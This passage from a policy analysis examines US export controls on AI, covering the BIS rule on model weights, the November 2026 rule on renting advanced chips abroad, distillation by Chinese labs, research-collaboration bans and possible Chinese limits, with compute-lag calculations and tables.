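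BIS gave several reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, and it judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. Independent researchers used open-weight models to study safety, and small companies used them to build products such as translation programs. BIS described this as its judgement "for now" and said it would watch for greater risks.

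BIS also accepted much of the argument against relying on controls over closed models. It wrote that architectures and supporting code were often public, or easier to work out than new weights were to train. It still expected the policy to work, in effect denying the fourth premise, because a foreign laboratory would lack both the finished weights and the thousands of chips needed to train its own.

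The rule put no new limits on using a closed model through its developer's service. A company in Shanghai could not have received GPT's weights, but the rule would not have stopped OpenAI from answering its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic imposed the bans on Chinese customers themselves. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

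### What the November 2026 rule covers

The rule that withdrew the control on weights also restricted renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared free to rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS now says its rules had prohibited this since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

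Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

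Centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

The limit allows much more post-training than pretraining. The next table shows how long 750 H100s would take for three jobs. The first two figures are based on DeepSeek's reported chip-hours and treat its H800s as equal to H100s. The last assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

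| Job | Computing needed | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Turn DeepSeek's base model into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Train the base model, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| Train a model the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | About 50 years |

A Chinese laboratory could therefore still rent enough chips to test a published reinforcement-learning method, but not enough in one place to pretrain a frontier model. This fits the rule's aim, which the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes as limiting China's use of American chips for training.

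The rule doesn't restrict papers, code or published weights, but its effect on closed models is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads it as covering a data centre whose permitted customer then trains or provides models for a Chinese company. If an American developer used servers in Singapore to answer requests from a Chinese-owned business, the servers' operator might need a licence.

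WilmerHale also doubts that existing law gives BIS the power to do all this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. It had also asked Congress to extend its powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule without affecting the controls on selling chips.

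Under American law, an access restriction thus applies to only one channel. If Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba are right, a ban can leave much of even that channel open.

### Whether published knowledge is going out of date

Supporters of restrictions can reply that the open channels are becoming less useful on their own. In 2023, OpenAI stopped describing how it trains its models. DeepMind delays some of its papers, and Alibaba has kept its largest models closed. A Chinese laboratory could read every published paper and still learn less about the frontier each year.

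How serious this is depends on whether leaders publish late or never. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, roughly the average in the studies by Ho and Mertens and their colleagues. The table shows how many times more computing power an outsider would need than a leader under three policies, if no outsider discovered the missing methods independently.

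| Leaders' policy | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything six months late | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Publish everything a year late | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Never publish methods worth half the yearly gain | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |

A fixed delay gives outsiders a fixed handicap. Permanent secrets add up, and within a few years they would matter as much as a large shortage of chips. ("Half the yearly gain" here means half on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.7 out of three.)

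So far, restricting access to closed models seems to delay the spread of methods more than prevent it. Other laboratories released similar models within months of o1, although OpenAI hadn't published its method. Some of the best published methods now come from China, so American secrecy can't take them out of circulation. Moonshot, for example, can use DeepSeek's attention design whatever OpenAI does.

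The steady lag between open and closed models is weaker evidence than it looks that published knowledge is enough to keep pace. Chinese laboratories may have kept up partly by distilling American models, which could have hidden a growing gap in methods. A ban that stopped distillation would be a good test. If Chinese models then fell further behind each year, with no change in their chip supply, published knowledge would look much less sufficient than it does today.

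Outsiders are probably falling behind fastest in data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which they can't work out from a paper on architecture. Published research and open-source projects still provide enough for a laboratory to build a strong model, but less of what it would need to build the best one.

### Whether chips decide who can use the ideas

Many countries can read the DeepSeek papers, but few have the skilled researchers and computing power to train DeepSeek-V3. China clearly has the researchers, as more than half of the DeepSeek authors in Zegart and Johnston's study had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. It is less certain that China has enough computing power, since the leading American laboratories may have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones.

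Published methods can be useful even to a laboratory with few chips. A method that saves computing power may matter more to a small laboratory than to a large one, because the small one might otherwise be unable to do the work at all. The exceptions are methods that save more as training runs grow, because a laboratory can't test them properly on a small cluster.

China's supply of chips also depends on American policy, which can change quickly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Ten months later it restricted renting similar chips abroad. Forecasting what Chinese laboratories can do with published research therefore requires guessing what American chip policy will be.

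Without access to closed models, China could still use published research to build a model some months behind the frontier, but probably not one that leads. Many other countries couldn't build their own models this way at all. A state with a handful of AI engineers and no large data centre gains little from a paper on mixture of experts. It could still run a small open-weight model, or pay a foreign company to run a larger one.

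### When a delay is all the policy seeks

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it only delays the flow. The Bureau of Industry and Security designed parts of the Diffusion Rule to create a delay. It set the chip allowances of some approved foreign data centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The bureau said one benefit would be time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the largest clusters and the strongest models' weights spread.

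A restriction can be useful even if some knowledge still gets through, because it can delay hostile users. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If hostile users get a comparable one six months later, software companies have six months to find and repair the worst flaws first. The repairs remain useful after the delay ends.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it, and only the part caused by the restriction should count, since Chinese models were already months behind before the latest safeguards. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months, which implies that a perfect ban would roughly double their lag. That estimate is uncertain. If the true figure is two months, the same policy would have about a third of the benefit and the same drawbacks.

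A ban means losing sales and giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to build their own alternatives, though the study of code copies around past restrictions is weak evidence of how strong that reason is. Companies also have reasons for a ban that don't depend on whether it delays competitors. For example, a developer may reasonably refuse to help a competitor copy its product even if the competitor would succeed anyway.

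### What three countries would lose

A thought experiment can compare the channels more directly than the real history, in which everything changed at once. Three equal countries, each somewhat behind the frontier, lose one thing each. One loses foreign closed models. Another loses foreign papers and code. The last can no longer buy or rent advanced chips abroad, and can't make its own, but keeps those it has. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

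- The bans work perfectly, and nothing else changes.
- Without a ban, each country's computing power would triple every year. Better methods would also triple what each chip can do, so effective compute would grow ninefold.
- The country without foreign papers and code keeps its old copies. Its own researchers improve methods by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of three.
- Training on a closed model's answers cuts the computing power needed for a new model threefold. Training on an open-weight model's answers cuts it twofold.

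This calculation uses the earlier method of converting a compute ratio into a lead in time. For example, after two years the country without new chips has improved its methods ninefold but has no more computing power than at the start. Its effective compute has grown ninefold instead of 81-fold. At ninefold growth a year, the country is one year behind where it would have been with new chips.

| What the country loses | After one month | After two years |
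|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Research help and new training answers stop at once; open-weight replacements are about four months older | New models need 1.5 times as much computing power, a loss of about 2 months |
| Foreign papers and code | About 6% less effective compute, a loss of 10 days | A quarter of the effective compute, a loss of 7 to 8 months |
| New chips | About 9% less effective compute, a loss of two weeks | A ninth of the effective compute, a loss of 12 months |

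A country cut off from closed models would notice the loss first. Its programmers would have to change tools immediately, and any business built on a foreign model would need a replacement. Countries cut off from new papers or new chips would hardly notice in the first month, because they could keep using the ones they had. After two years, though, they would be worse off than the first country. Open-weight models would have replaced most of what it lost, while the other two would have fallen further behind each month.

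The numbers for closed models and for papers are much less certain than the order of events. If training on the outputs of open-weight models didn't help, losing access to closed models would set the isolated researchers back six months instead of two. If they improved methods by a factor of 2.5 a year, losing foreign papers would delay them by only about two months. If they made no progress, the delay would be 12 months, the same as from losing new chips.

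Closed models could also become more important for carrying out research. If access to the best ones let a country improve its methods fourfold a year instead of threefold, a country without access would lose nearly five months over two years, and the loss would keep growing instead of levelling off. The argument that restrictions on closed models cut off only a small part of the flow would then get weaker every year, even if as many papers were published as before.

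The experiment also shows how much published research helps a country short of chips. The country without new chips ends with nine times its original effective compute if it can use foreign papers, but only 2.25 times if it can't. Chip controls don't make the papers less useful to it.

The November rule threatens computing power that Chinese companies already rent, so it could affect them within months. In practice, some papers would still get through a ban via travellers, students and copies on foreign websites, and some access to banned closed models would continue through resellers.

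### Restricting research as well

If restricting access to closed models doesn't stop enough of the flow, a government might try to restrict other channels. Some members of Congress want to limit research ties with China. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China and stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. The SAFE Research Act, which the House of Representatives added to its defence bill later that year, would have denied federal funding to scientists who collaborated with institutions tied to hostile governments.

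Supporters of such bills have a point even though the papers are published, because co-authors can pass on know-how that never reaches the finished paper. American public money may also pay for some of it. But know-how moves in both directions. Chinese institutions had authors on 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and a ban would cut Americans off from people who could explain those papers.

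A ban on joint work between the United States and China would leave each country free to read what the other publishes. Only about 3% of the papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors from both countries, so most of the exchange through papers would continue. The indirect effects could be larger. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States already report being afraid of association with China, and a ban might lead some to leave, taking with them the know-how it was meant to protect.

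### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

The United States could also limit the use of Chinese open-weight models, which would mainly affect knowledge coming into the country. According to Fedasiuk, the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 divided Washington into two camps. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, because of security risks and the alleged theft of American technology. The other, which includes many software engineers who rely on these models, warns that restrictions would harm American developers.

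On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said the next day that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains from their popularity. The investor Bill Gurley argued more broadly that licensing open models as a danger goes against the free-market principles behind American innovation.

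Fedasiuk proposes a narrower policy. He would sanction companies that use large-scale fraud to extract answers from closed models, but wouldn't punish distillation itself, which American companies also use. He adds that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. His distinction is sensible, but the government would still have to prove which company was behind the fraudulent accounts. So far, the American companies making the accusations hold most of the detailed evidence.

 

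A ban on Chinese weights would deprive American researchers of some of their best material. Among the 2026 papers in Dunivin's study that used a single family of models and had no observed link to China, about 9% used Chinese open-weight models. Researchers could still read about the methods in the accompanying papers, but they couldn't study the models' internal workings or train them further. Chinese developers would lose American users and the bug reports and improvements those users send back, but hardly any knowledge of how to build models.

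### If Beijing restricted its own models

Beijing has reportedly considered its own limits on foreign access to China's best models. The reasons would resemble the American ones. If Chinese models became capable enough to help a foreign military or a commercial rival, officials might prefer that outsiders use them under supervision or not at all.

| Measure | What the United States would stop receiving | What China would stop receiving |
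|---|---|---|
| American ban on joint research | Know-how from Chinese co-authors | Know-how from American co-authors |
| American ban on Chinese open-weight models | Cheap models that it can study and retrain | American users' improvements and feedback |
| Chinese limits on foreign access | New weights, and the architectures that come with them | Improvements from users in every restricted country |

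Chinese government limits on releasing model weights would hurt more countries than an American ban on Chinese weights, because developers in Europe, South Korea and the Gulf would also lose access to new models. Even without the weights, SK Telecom could have copied DeepSeek-V3's dimensions from a technical report, but companies that stop releasing weights have much less reason to describe their architectures.

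The American government would also find closed Chinese models harder to test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. With a closed model, it would have to send its secret test questions to computers the developer controls, if it could get an account. Americans could still run copies of the older open models, but would learn less from them about current Chinese abilities with every new release.
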